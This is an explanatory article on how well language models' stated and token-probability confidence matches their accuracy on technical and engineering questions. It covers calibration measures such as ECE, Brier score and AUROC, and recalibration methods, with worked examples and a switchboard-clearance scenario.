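# How well language models' confidence matches their accuracy on technical questions, and what this means for engineering use

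## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A language model can answer a question and also give its confidence, a number meant to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. The confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right. People applied the same standard to weather forecasts long before language models existed. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70 per cent if it rains on seven in ten of the days for which they gave a 70 per cent chance of rain.

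A model's confidence matters to an engineer who has to decide what to do with its answer. Suppose an engineer laying out an electrical room asks a model how much clear depth US workplace rules require in front of a switchboard that runs at 277 volts to ground and that electricians will service while it is live. The model answers 3.5 feet, with 80 per cent confidence. The engineer can use that figure, look up the rule, or discard the answer and try another source. Looking up the rule takes a few minutes, but a wrong figure may go unnoticed until an inspector measures the finished room. How confident the model should be before the engineer skips the check depends on the time the check takes and the consequences of an error. The engineer can use the model's confidence to make that judgement only if answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right about four times in five.

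US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, set three minimum depths for 151 to 600 volts: 3 feet if nothing live or grounded faces the switchboard, 3.5 feet if grounded parts face it, and 4 feet if the worker stands between exposed live parts on both sides. So 3.5 feet is the right minimum only when grounded parts face the switchboard, and the engineer never mentioned the layout.

### From tokens to an answer

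Given the text so far, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, with more likely tokens picked more often, so the same question can produce 3.5 feet on one run and 4 feet on the next.

The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then adapt it with example answers or with reinforcement learning, in which outputs earn rewards (Yang, Han and colleagues, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, 2026). The rewards may come from people's ratings or, where the solution is known, from an automatic check. This later training can distort the model's confidence. Many recent models also write out some reasoning before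 they answer, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes a setting that controls how many tokens go into it.

This process doesn't record how often the model is right about clearances, so researchers have to estimate its confidence by other means. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for doing this and sorts them into three families: those that use token probabilities, those that use the model's stated confidence, and those that use agreement between repeated answers.

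### Token probability

In a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single token, the letter of an option. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the usual way to measure the model's confidence in each option. The prompt ends with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", and the researcher takes the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token and rescales them to sum to one. If B's rescaled probability is 0.8, the model's confidence in B is 80 per cent.

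A longer answer needs a rule for combining its tokens. The direct one, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, is to multiply the probabilities of the $L$ tokens together:

$$C = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_L.$$

This measure tends to give longer answers lower confidence. Ten tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give a product of only 0.35. Many researchers instead take the geometric mean, $C^{1/L}$, which is 0.9 for the same answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) uses this version.

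Both figures measure how likely the model was to write those words, not how likely the words are to be true. They can be too low or too high as estimates of whether an answer is correct. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that one answer can be worded many ways. "3.5 feet", "42 inches" and "three and a half feet" split the probability among them, so each looks less likely than the answer they share. Familiar wording raises the probability, even for a false statement. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which every word follows naturally from the ones before it. A clearance that appears often in the training text could score well for the same reason, even in a room where it does not apply.

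An answer's token probability also depends on the text that comes before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and changed only the preceding text. The average token probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers also changed, so a simple change of scale cannot explain the difference. Reports of token probabilities should therefore include the prompt.

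Reasoning can change how a model's answer probabilities relate to its accuracy. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the open model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and off. A higher probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but could be associated with wrong ones when it was on. A plausible explanation is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer before the model states it, so the answer's tokens get a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

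In practice, whether engineers can use token probabilities often depends on access. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read them, but customers of a commercial model can see only what the company returns. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a setting that returns the log probability of each output token, with up to five alternatives at each position. For the later GPT-5 series, however, the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. These are users' reports, and companies change such settings, but limited access helps explain why so much research on token probabilities uses small open models.

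### Stated confidence

Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is, which requires no special access. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which shows the model the question and its own full answer and asks for a score from 0 (completely unsure) to 100 (absolutely certain). Other prompts ask for the answer and the score together, or for several best guesses with a probability for each. In a hybrid method called P(True), the model judges whether a proposed answer is true or false and the researcher reads the probability of the token for "true", so this method does require access to token probabilities.

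When a model states that it is 80 per cent confident, it generates the number like the rest of its text, as a likely continuation of what came before. Stated confidence is still appealing because it concerns the answer's meaning and not its wording. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that such expressions imitate how people write about certainty in the training data. The numbers that Xiong and colleagues collected in 2023 from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit that explanation. Most were between 80 and 100 per cent, usually in multiples of five, and they were well above the models' accuracy.

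Those models are long out of date, but Kim and Kang found a related weakness in newer, small models. They supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. The stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from plausible wrong ones, and it changed with how a correct answer was written. This weakness could matter when an engineer pastes in a colleague's figure and asks how sure the model is.

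### Agreement across samples

The engineer could instead put the switchboard question to the model ten times. If eight runs give 3.5 feet, the confidence in that answer is 80 per cent. In general, if $k$ of $M$ runs give an answer, the confidence in it is $k/M$. This method needs only the text of the answers and a rule for deciding that "42 inches" and "3.5 feet" count as the same. It takes more computation than a single answer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that some methods take 2 to 20 times as much, or more.

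The method assumes that a model will repeat an answer it knows and vary its answers when it is guessing. This is often true, but a model can also repeat a mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra samples for each question and identified the errors that appeared in every one. In the Qwen and Llama model families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew larger, while the number of repeated errors held steady or rose slightly. An agreement-based detector that did well on the varying errors distinguished repeated errors from correct answers about as well as chance, and sometimes worse.

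Newer reasoning models have the same problem. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3 on five question sets, changing only whether reasoning was on. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on, so comparing repeated answers was less likely to reveal an error. For the smaller model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, the chance of a match rose from 65 to 77 per cent. Reasoning also made errors less common. The share of questions answered correctly in fewer than half the runs fell, on average, from 37 to 14 per cent.

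### A property of groups

All three sources produce a number between 0 and 1, and the test of calibration is the same for each. For every value $p$ that the confidence takes,

$$P(\text{the answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Liu and colleagues define a model as perfectly calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Models that are not perfectly calibrated are usually overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than their accuracy across a group of answers.

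Calibration is a property of a group of answers. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 will be right and 20 wrong. The answer about the switchboard is one of these 100. The engineer knows that about four in five answers in the group are right, but cannot tell from the confidence figure whether this one is.

Calibration also depends on which questions are grouped together. Suppose 50 of the 100 questions ask for definitions and the other 50 ask for values from code tables, and the model gets 48 of the definitions and 32 of the table values right. It is right on 80 of the 100 questions, so its 80 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated overall. But an engineer who asks only about code tables gets correct answers 64 per cent of the time at that same confidence. A good result on general knowledge therefore cannot be assumed to hold for hydraulics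 or telecommunications.

A calibrated confidence in one answer also doesn't show what the alternatives are. Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence, which concerns a specific answer, from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers. A model with 60 per cent confidence in 3.5 feet might put the other 40 per cent on 4 feet, which would give the engineer a specific alternative to check, or spread it over a dozen values.

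### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, regardless of the model's confidence in them. If two models each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right, they have the same accuracy even if their confidence differs.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer 70 per cent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B gives 99 per cent to its 70 right answers and 90 per cent to its 30 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 96 per cent, but anyone who has seen its past results can separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its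 average level, and only Model B has it.

The engineer would rather have Model B if someone has first tested it on questions with known answers. Without that test, its 90 per cent is misleading. Model A's stated confidence already matches its accuracy, so the engineer can use it to estimate how many answers in a batch are wrong, but not which ones.

Real models show the same separation. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, both from April 2025, on 48 GPQA Diamond questions with 20 runs each. Each model's most frequent answer was right 48 per cent of the time. Average agreement between runs was 89 per cent for the larger model and 82 per cent for the smaller, so the larger model was more overconfident at the same accuracy. In Ding's main data, which 53 course participants collected with 50 runs per question, GPT-4.1 reached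 at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. An exploratory check on three later Claude models, up to Claude Opus 4.7, suggested the same pattern. The same remedy can also affect calibration and discrimination differently. Xiong and colleagues found that better prompts could greatly reduce the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy, but telling right answers from wrong ones remained difficult.

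### Technical question sets and engineering work

To measure calibration, researchers need questions with known answers. A technical benchmark is a set of such questions from a technical field. According to *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), broad benchmarks contain few engineering questions, and most of those test factual recall in multiple-choice form.

Researchers prefer multiple choice because a script can mark thousands of answers without an expert, and the probability a model assigns to a letter can be used directly as its confidence. With free text, someone must first decide whether each answer is right, so a lenient marker and a strict one will find different calibration in the same model.

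However, the multiple-choice format introduces its own distortions. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and agreement can hardly fall below a quarter even if the model picks at random. Some of the agreement in Ding's study came from a bias toward options in certain positions, which can't affect an engineer's question that has no listed options. The options also help the model a great deal, because it can assume that the right answer is among them and that the question contains enough information to find it.

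The switchboard question comes with no such guarantee. A fair multiple-choice version would have to state what faces the equipment. In the actual room, that might be a bare concrete wall, and the engineer would have to decide whether concrete counts as grounded. The eCFR treats concrete, brick and tile walls as grounded in a note to the table for equipment above 600 volts, but the table for lower voltages has no such note. The best reply to the original question may well be a clarifying question, which multiple-choice sets rarely include as an option.

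Zhou and colleagues divide engineering problems into three levels, which they illustrate with a drone. At the lowest level, the model computes the energy a drone uses at 200 watts for 30 minutes. At the middle level, it works out whether a given battery can support a 6-kilometre trip that is half uphill. Both problems have one right answer, so calibration has its ordinary meaning. At the top level, the model designs a delivery drone that balances range, payload and cost, with some of the constraints missing. This task has no single correct answer, and markers score the work against a list of criteria. Someone has to decide what would count as a right design before asking whether 80 per cent confidence in it is calibrated.

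Question sets don't cover all of an engineer's responsibilities. The *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) has 57,750 items across nine engineering fields, but it explicitly excludes responsibility for stamped designs, local choices of code, and certification of compliance, because these depend on context and liability that no benchmark can supply. Even if a model were perfectly calibrated on these items, the engineer who signs the drawing of the electrical room would still have to find out which code the local authority has adopted.

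## How calibration is measured

To measure calibration, a researcher needs to know the model's confidence in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that most benchmarks already supply both. They reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine recent releases, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. Engineers who want to know how well a particular model is calibrated therefore have to rely on outside tests or run their own.

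A small invented example shows how the usual measures work. A model answers 100 technical questions and gives a confidence for each answer. Of the 80 answers it gives at 0.95 confidence, 64 are right, and of the 20 it gives at 0.60, 8 are right.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Average 0.88 | 100 | 72 | 28 | 0.72 |

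The model's average confidence is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.72, so it is overconfident by 0.16. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, call this difference the calibration gap:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i).$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $p_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence. But a gap near zero can be misleading, because overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others. Measuring the gap separately at different levels of confidence addresses this problem.

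### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots a model's share of right answers against its confidence. The researcher groups answers with similar confidence into bins and draws one point for each bin, with the bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of right answers on the vertical axis. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

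The example has two points, one at (0.95, 0.80) and one at (0.60, 0.40). Both are below the diagonal, by 0.15 and 0.20.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. The point at 0.60 is based on only 20 answers. If the model's true accuracy at that confidence is 0.40, a new batch of 20 would have between 6 and 10 right answers only about three times in four. The standard error of the share right is about 0.11 for these 20 answers and about 0.04 for the 80 answers at 0.95. A histogram of the answer counts next to the diagram helps readers judge how much to trust each point.

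### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

$M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $|B_m|$ is how many there are. The terms $\text{acc}(B_m)$ and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that bin. For the example,

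$$\text{ECE} = 0.8 \times |0.80-0.95| + 0.2 \times |0.40-0.60| = 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16.$$

This ECE of 0.16 equals the calibration gap because the model is overconfident in both bins. ECE has no sign, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest distance between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 0.20 here. It suits cases where even one badly wrong level of confidence would be dangerous, but the largest distance is often in the bin with the fewest answers.

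A low ECE does not mean that a model's confidence is useful. A model that always states its average accuracy, as Model A in the previous section does with 0.72, has an ECE of zero. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can also produce a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. For example, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time and always states 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02, even if it has no estimate of its own accuracy.

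### How the choice of bins changes ECE

ECE also depends on how the researcher draws the bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel inside a bin, as they do in the calibration gap. If 16 of the 20 answers at 0.60 had been right, the model would have been underconfident there, but ECE would still be 0.16 with separate bins for 0.60 and 0.95. With one wide bin from 0.5 to 1, it would be only 0.08, the difference between the average confidence of 0.88 and the accuracy of 0.80.

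Splitting a bin in two can raise expected calibration error (ECE) or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. Very narrow bins can overstate miscalibration, because with few answers in each, chance alone produces a gap between confidence and accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.80 confidence, the share of right answers will differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average.

The choice of bins can change the expected calibration error (ECE) enough to matter in practice. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for its confidence, from 0 to 100, on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge. With 10, 15 and 20 equal-width bins, the same answers gave ECEs of 0.082, 0.095 and 0.102, respectively. With 10 bins holding equal numbers of answers, the ECE was 0.051.

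The main cause was that models use few of the available numbers. Across the six main models and three question sets that Dai and Wang tested, each model's three most common values accounted for 78 to 92 per cent of its responses. Most bins are then nearly empty, and moving a boundary slightly can shift many answers at once. Because models favour round numbers, it also matters which bin includes the boundary value, and papers differ on this. With ten bins, the rule that Guo and colleagues use puts a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin that ends at 0.90, while Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, put it in the bin that starts there.

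Researchers have tried several ways to fix the problems with binning. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers and sets the number of bins by a formula, which gives 11 for 1,000 questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps ten equal-width bins and adds an eleventh for a confidence of exactly 1. ffrench-Constant and colleagues add a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that has no bin boundaries. They found a binned ECE of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The smoothed values were 0.059 and 0.115, a much wider gap between the two models.

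Comparing ECE values within one study is usually safer than relying on the absolute figures. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed ECE under five binning rules for a decision model called Laya. The ECE of the model's original confidence ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 depending on the rule, but two recalibrated versions had a lower ECE under every rule, and the ranking of the three stayed the same. An ECE of 0.08 in one paper and 0.05 in another could come from the same model giving the same answers if the papers used different binning rules.

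### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

In the example, each right answer at 0.95 costs $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ and each wrong one costs $0.95^2 = 0.9025$. At 0.60, a right answer costs 0.16 and a wrong one 0.36. The total is

$$64(0.0025)+16(0.9025)+8(0.16)+12(0.36) = 20.2,$$

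and dividing by 100 gives 0.202. The 16 confident mistakes account for 14.44 of the 20.2.

A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the model gives confidence $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The last term does not depend on $p$, and the other is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. ffrench-Constant and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure because it has this property and does not require choosing bins.

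To judge whether 0.202 is a good Brier score, an engineer can compare it with the score from giving every answer a confidence of 0.72, the model's average accuracy. The squared error is then $0.28^2$ for each of the 72 right answers and $0.72^2$ for each of the 28 wrong ones, which averages to 0.2016. That is very slightly better than 0.202, so by this measure the model's confidence adds nothing to knowing that it is right 72 per cent of the time.

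### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

That result may seem odd, since answers at 0.95 were right twice as often as answers at 0.60. The explanation comes from splitting the Brier score into three parts, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy did in 1973. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the split by applying the expected-cost equation above to each level of confidence and adding the results:

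$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

The three parts are

$$\text{reliability}=\sum_k w_k(p_k-r_k)^2,\quad \text{resolution}=\sum_k w_k(r_k-\bar{y})^2,\quad \text{uncertainty}=\bar{y}(1-\bar{y}).$$

Here $k$ labels a level of confidence, $w_k$ is the share of answers at that level, $p_k$ is their confidence, $r_k$ is the share of them that are right, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall accuracy. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same confidence, but small extra terms appear if their confidence is only similar.

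Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration. Despite its name, lower is better. In the example it is

$$0.8(0.15)^2+0.2(0.20)^2 = 0.026.$$

Resolution is the reward for sorting answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the average, and higher is better:

$$0.8(0.80-0.72)^2+0.2(0.40-0.72)^2 = 0.0256.$$

Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and equals $0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.2016$, the same as the score for always saying 0.72. The full Brier score is $0.026-0.0256+0.2016 = 0.202$. The model's confidence carries information, but the penalty for overconfidence cancels that benefit almost exactly. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) treats a forecast as useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition to proper scores in general.

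Because of the uncertainty term, Brier scores are hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.97 scores 0.029, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions designed to provoke different kinds of error, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best (lowest) Brier score, at 0.103, but Claude answered 76.0 per cent of the questions correctly and Gemini 82.7 per cent. If each model had always stated its average accuracy as its confidence, Claude would have scored about 0.182 and Gemini about 0.143. Despite the tie, Claude's confidence therefore improved on its baseline by about 0.08 and Gemini's by about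 0.04.

A model can do worse than one baseline and modestly better than another. ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare every model with 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating a confidence of 0.25 each time. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, slightly worse. But it answered 67.3 per cent of the questions correctly, and always stating 0.673 would have scored 0.220, so its confidence was still useful.

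When two models answer the same questions, comparing them question by question is better because hard questions raise both models' errors, and taking the difference removes much of the noise this causes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which scores models' forecasts of real events, subtracts one model's squared error from the other's on each question and averages the differences. It then repeats the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the questions to get a range for the average difference.

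### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but its meaning is simpler. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p^{+}>p^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(p^{+}=p^{-}),$$

where $p^{+}$ is the confidence in the right answer and $p^{-}$ the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

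The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make $72 \times 28 = 2{,}016$ pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in $64 \times 12 = 768$ of them. The two are tied in $64 \times 16 + 8 \times 12 = 1{,}120$. So

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{768+560}{2{,}016} \approx 0.66.$$

More than half of the pairs are ties, which is common when a model uses only a few confidence values. Some papers define AUROC without the term for ties. Taken literally, that definition would give 0.38 here and make mildly useful confidence scores look worse than chance.

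AUROC depends only on the order of the answers by confidence. Lowering every confidence by 0.10 would change a model's calibration but not its AUROC. For this reason, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment. That is fair for someone who sees a single confidence score and has to decide whether to believe it. But an engineer who has time to check only 20 answers out of 100 needs the order to choose which ones to check.

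*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found that models with good calibration did not necessarily have good discrimination.

AUROC becomes unstable when a model makes few errors. Suppose a stronger model gets 97 of 100 questions right, 90 of them at 0.95 confidence and 7 at 0.60. Of its three wrong answers, one is at 0.95 and two are at 0.60. Its AUROC is 0.80. If two of the errors were at 0.95, it would fall to 0.63, and if all three were at 0.60, it would rise to 0.96. To collect 28 errors, as many as in the main example, a researcher would have to ask this model more than 900 questions. The problem grows as models improve, which is a reason to check how many errors any AUROC is based on.

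### Error rate against coverage

In selective answering, the engineer uses only answers above a confidence threshold and withholds or checks the rest. A curve of error rate against coverage shows the result for every possible threshold. For a threshold $t$,

$$\text{coverage}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_i\ge t],\qquad
\text{error}(t)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i\ge t](1-y_i)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i\ge t]}.$$

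The symbol $\mathbf{1}[p_i\ge t]$ equals 1 if the confidence in answer $i$ is at least $t$, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is thus the share of questions answered, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. (For numerical ranges, coverage means the share of ranges that contain the true value.)

At a threshold of 0.60 or lower, the example model answers everything and 28 per cent of its answers are wrong. At a threshold of 0.95, coverage falls to 80 per cent and the error rate falls to 20 per cent (16 of 80). Withholding 20 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 28 per cent. A model with perfect discrimination would have kept all 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, for an error rate of 10 per cent.

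The curve has only these two points because the model uses only two levels of confidence. An engineer who wanted to accept just 50 answers would have to pick them at random from the 80 given 0.95 confidence, and could expect 20 per cent of them to be wrong.

Withholding the 20 answers catches 12 of the 28 errors, or 43 per cent, and keeps 64 of the 72 right answers, or 89 per cent. The average of these two shares is 0.66, which equals the AUROC, as it always does when there are only two levels of confidence. With more levels, AUROC combines the results of all thresholds, so a model with a good AUROC can still do poorly at the one an engineer plans to use. The right threshold depends on how much work it takes to check an answer and how much harm an error would do.

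A fair comparison between two methods has to hold coverage, the share of questions answered, constant, because any method can reduce errors by answering fewer questions. Zong and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. When it answered almost everything, 53 per cent of its answers were wrong. When they told it that it could say "I don't know", the error rate fell to 22 per cent, but it answered only 29 per cent of the questions.

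They then compared two other methods at the same coverage of 56 per cent. The first kept the answers with the highest stated confidence. The second used a prompt that listed the points for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", along with principles such as telling the truth. The second method was better calibrated over all the questions, with an ECE of 0.10 against 0.17. But 36 per cent of its accepted answers were wrong, against 32 per cent for the first, so an engineer who chose between them by ECE would have accepted more wrong answers.

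### Scores that are not probabilities

ECE and the Brier score require a probability. Many studies ask the model for a score from 1 to 5, which is not a probability until someone chooses a conversion. Dividing by 5 turns a 4 into 0.80. Dai and Wang instead use

$$\hat{c} = \frac{c-l}{u-l},$$

where $c$ is the score, $l$ is the lowest possible score and $u$ the highest, so that a 4 becomes 0.75. The difference is larger at the bottom of the scale, where a 1 becomes 0.20 by one rule and 0 by the other. If a model scores every answer 4 and is right 75 per cent of the time, it is perfectly calibrated under one conversion and overconfident under the other. AUROC and the error-coverage curve avoid the problem because both conversions keep the scores in the same order.

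A telecommunications study shows how much ECE can depend on this conversion. In *Enhancing Confidence Estimation in Telco LLMs via Twin-Pass CoT-Ensembling*, Saenko, Gajjar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 3 models for scores from 1 to 5 and reported the results as ECE, but their descriptions of the method and the metric give no conversion. On one set of 150 questions, the smallest model was right 69.3 per cent of the time and had an ECE of 0.800. They also report that essentially all its scores were 4 or 5. Given those figures, ECE could not exceed about 0.48 under either of the conversions above. The ECE values and the percentage improvements calculated from them depend on the conversion, but the claim that the scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones does not.

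Studies differ in how they treat replies with no usable answer. Tao and colleagues left out replies that did not follow the required format. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave each unusable reply a random answer at 25 per cent confidence, arguing that leaving them out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

### Recalibration

If a model has answered enough questions with known answers, an engineer can correct its confidence. The most direct method, histogram binning, replaces each confidence with the share of answers in its bin that were right. In the example, 0.95 becomes 0.80 and 0.60 becomes 0.40. ECE falls from 0.16 to 0, and the Brier score falls from 0.202 to 0.176 because the reliability penalty of 0.026 disappears. Resolution and AUROC stay the same because the answers stay in the same bins and the bins stay in the same order. The curve of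 error against coverage also keeps its shape, though its confidence thresholds change.

These results come from the same 100 questions used to derive the correction, which guaranteed an ECE of zero, so a real test requires new questions.

Histogram binning estimates a separate number for every bin. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling need fewer numbers because they apply one formula to every answer. For a single confidence $p$, both start from its log-odds,

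$$z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 for a confidence of 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns log-odds back into a probability.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds by one number, the temperature $T$, to give a new confidence $q$:

$$q = \sigma(z/T).$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5, and one below 1 pushes it away. The engineer chooses the $T$ that makes the marked answers most probable, which means minimising

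$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln q_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-q_i)\bigr].$$

For the example, the best temperature is about 2.17. It lowers 0.95 to 0.795, which is almost exactly right, but it lowers 0.60 only to 0.55, when it should be 0.40. No positive temperature can move a confidence across 0.5. ECE on these questions falls to about 0.03 and the Brier score to 0.180.

**Platt scaling** uses two numbers, a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

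$$q = \sigma(az+b).$$

The shift $b$ lets the method move confidence across 0.5. With $a \approx 0.71$ and $b \approx -0.69$, it turns 0.95 into 0.80 and 0.60 into 0.40. Two parameters can always fit two confidence levels exactly, so this fit is little evidence of how well the method would work on a model that uses twenty levels.

Guo and colleagues describe the original version of temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores for all the options of a multiple-choice question by $T$ before turning them into probabilities. As $T$ rises, confidence falls toward $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options, so with four options a confidence of 0.60 can drop below 0.5. The chosen answer never changes, so accuracy stays the same. This version requires the scores or token probabilities for all the options. The version for a single confidence value also works on stated confidence and on agreement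 across samples.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both need a set of questions with known answers, the model's confidence in each of its answers, and whether each was correct. Guo and colleagues assume that these questions come from the same distribution as the ones the model will face later. An engineer who fits a temperature on general-knowledge questions and uses it on hydraulics questions breaks that assumption. Temperature scaling can use fewer questions because it estimates only one number. Platt scaling estimates a slope and a shift, so it needs answers at several levels of confidence, with enough right and wrong ones to show how accuracy changes between levels. If nearly every answer has the same confidence, many combinations of slope and shift fit equally well.

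More flexible methods need even more data. In 2017, Guo and colleagues recalibrated a network that sorted images into 100 categories. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent, but a method with thousands of parameters raised it to 25.5 per cent because it overfitted the 5,000 images used for recalibration. The more recent test on the Laya model used 1,065 labelled items. With ten equal-width bins, temperature scaling fitted separately for each group of items reduced ECE from 0.143 to 0.073. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising series of steps, reduced it only to 0.108.

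Neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling can correct a confidence of exactly 100 per cent, because its log-odds are infinite. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68 per cent of its answers, and 79 per cent of those were right. An engineer could replace 100 with a slightly lower number, such as 99, before scaling, or use histogram binning and treat 100 as 79 per cent.

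### Which measure answers which question

The right measure depends on how the engineer will use the model's confidence. The table gives the results for the 100 questions before and after recalibration to 0.80 and 0.40.

| Practical question | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model overestimate how many answers in a batch are right? | Calibration gap | 0.16 too high | 0 |
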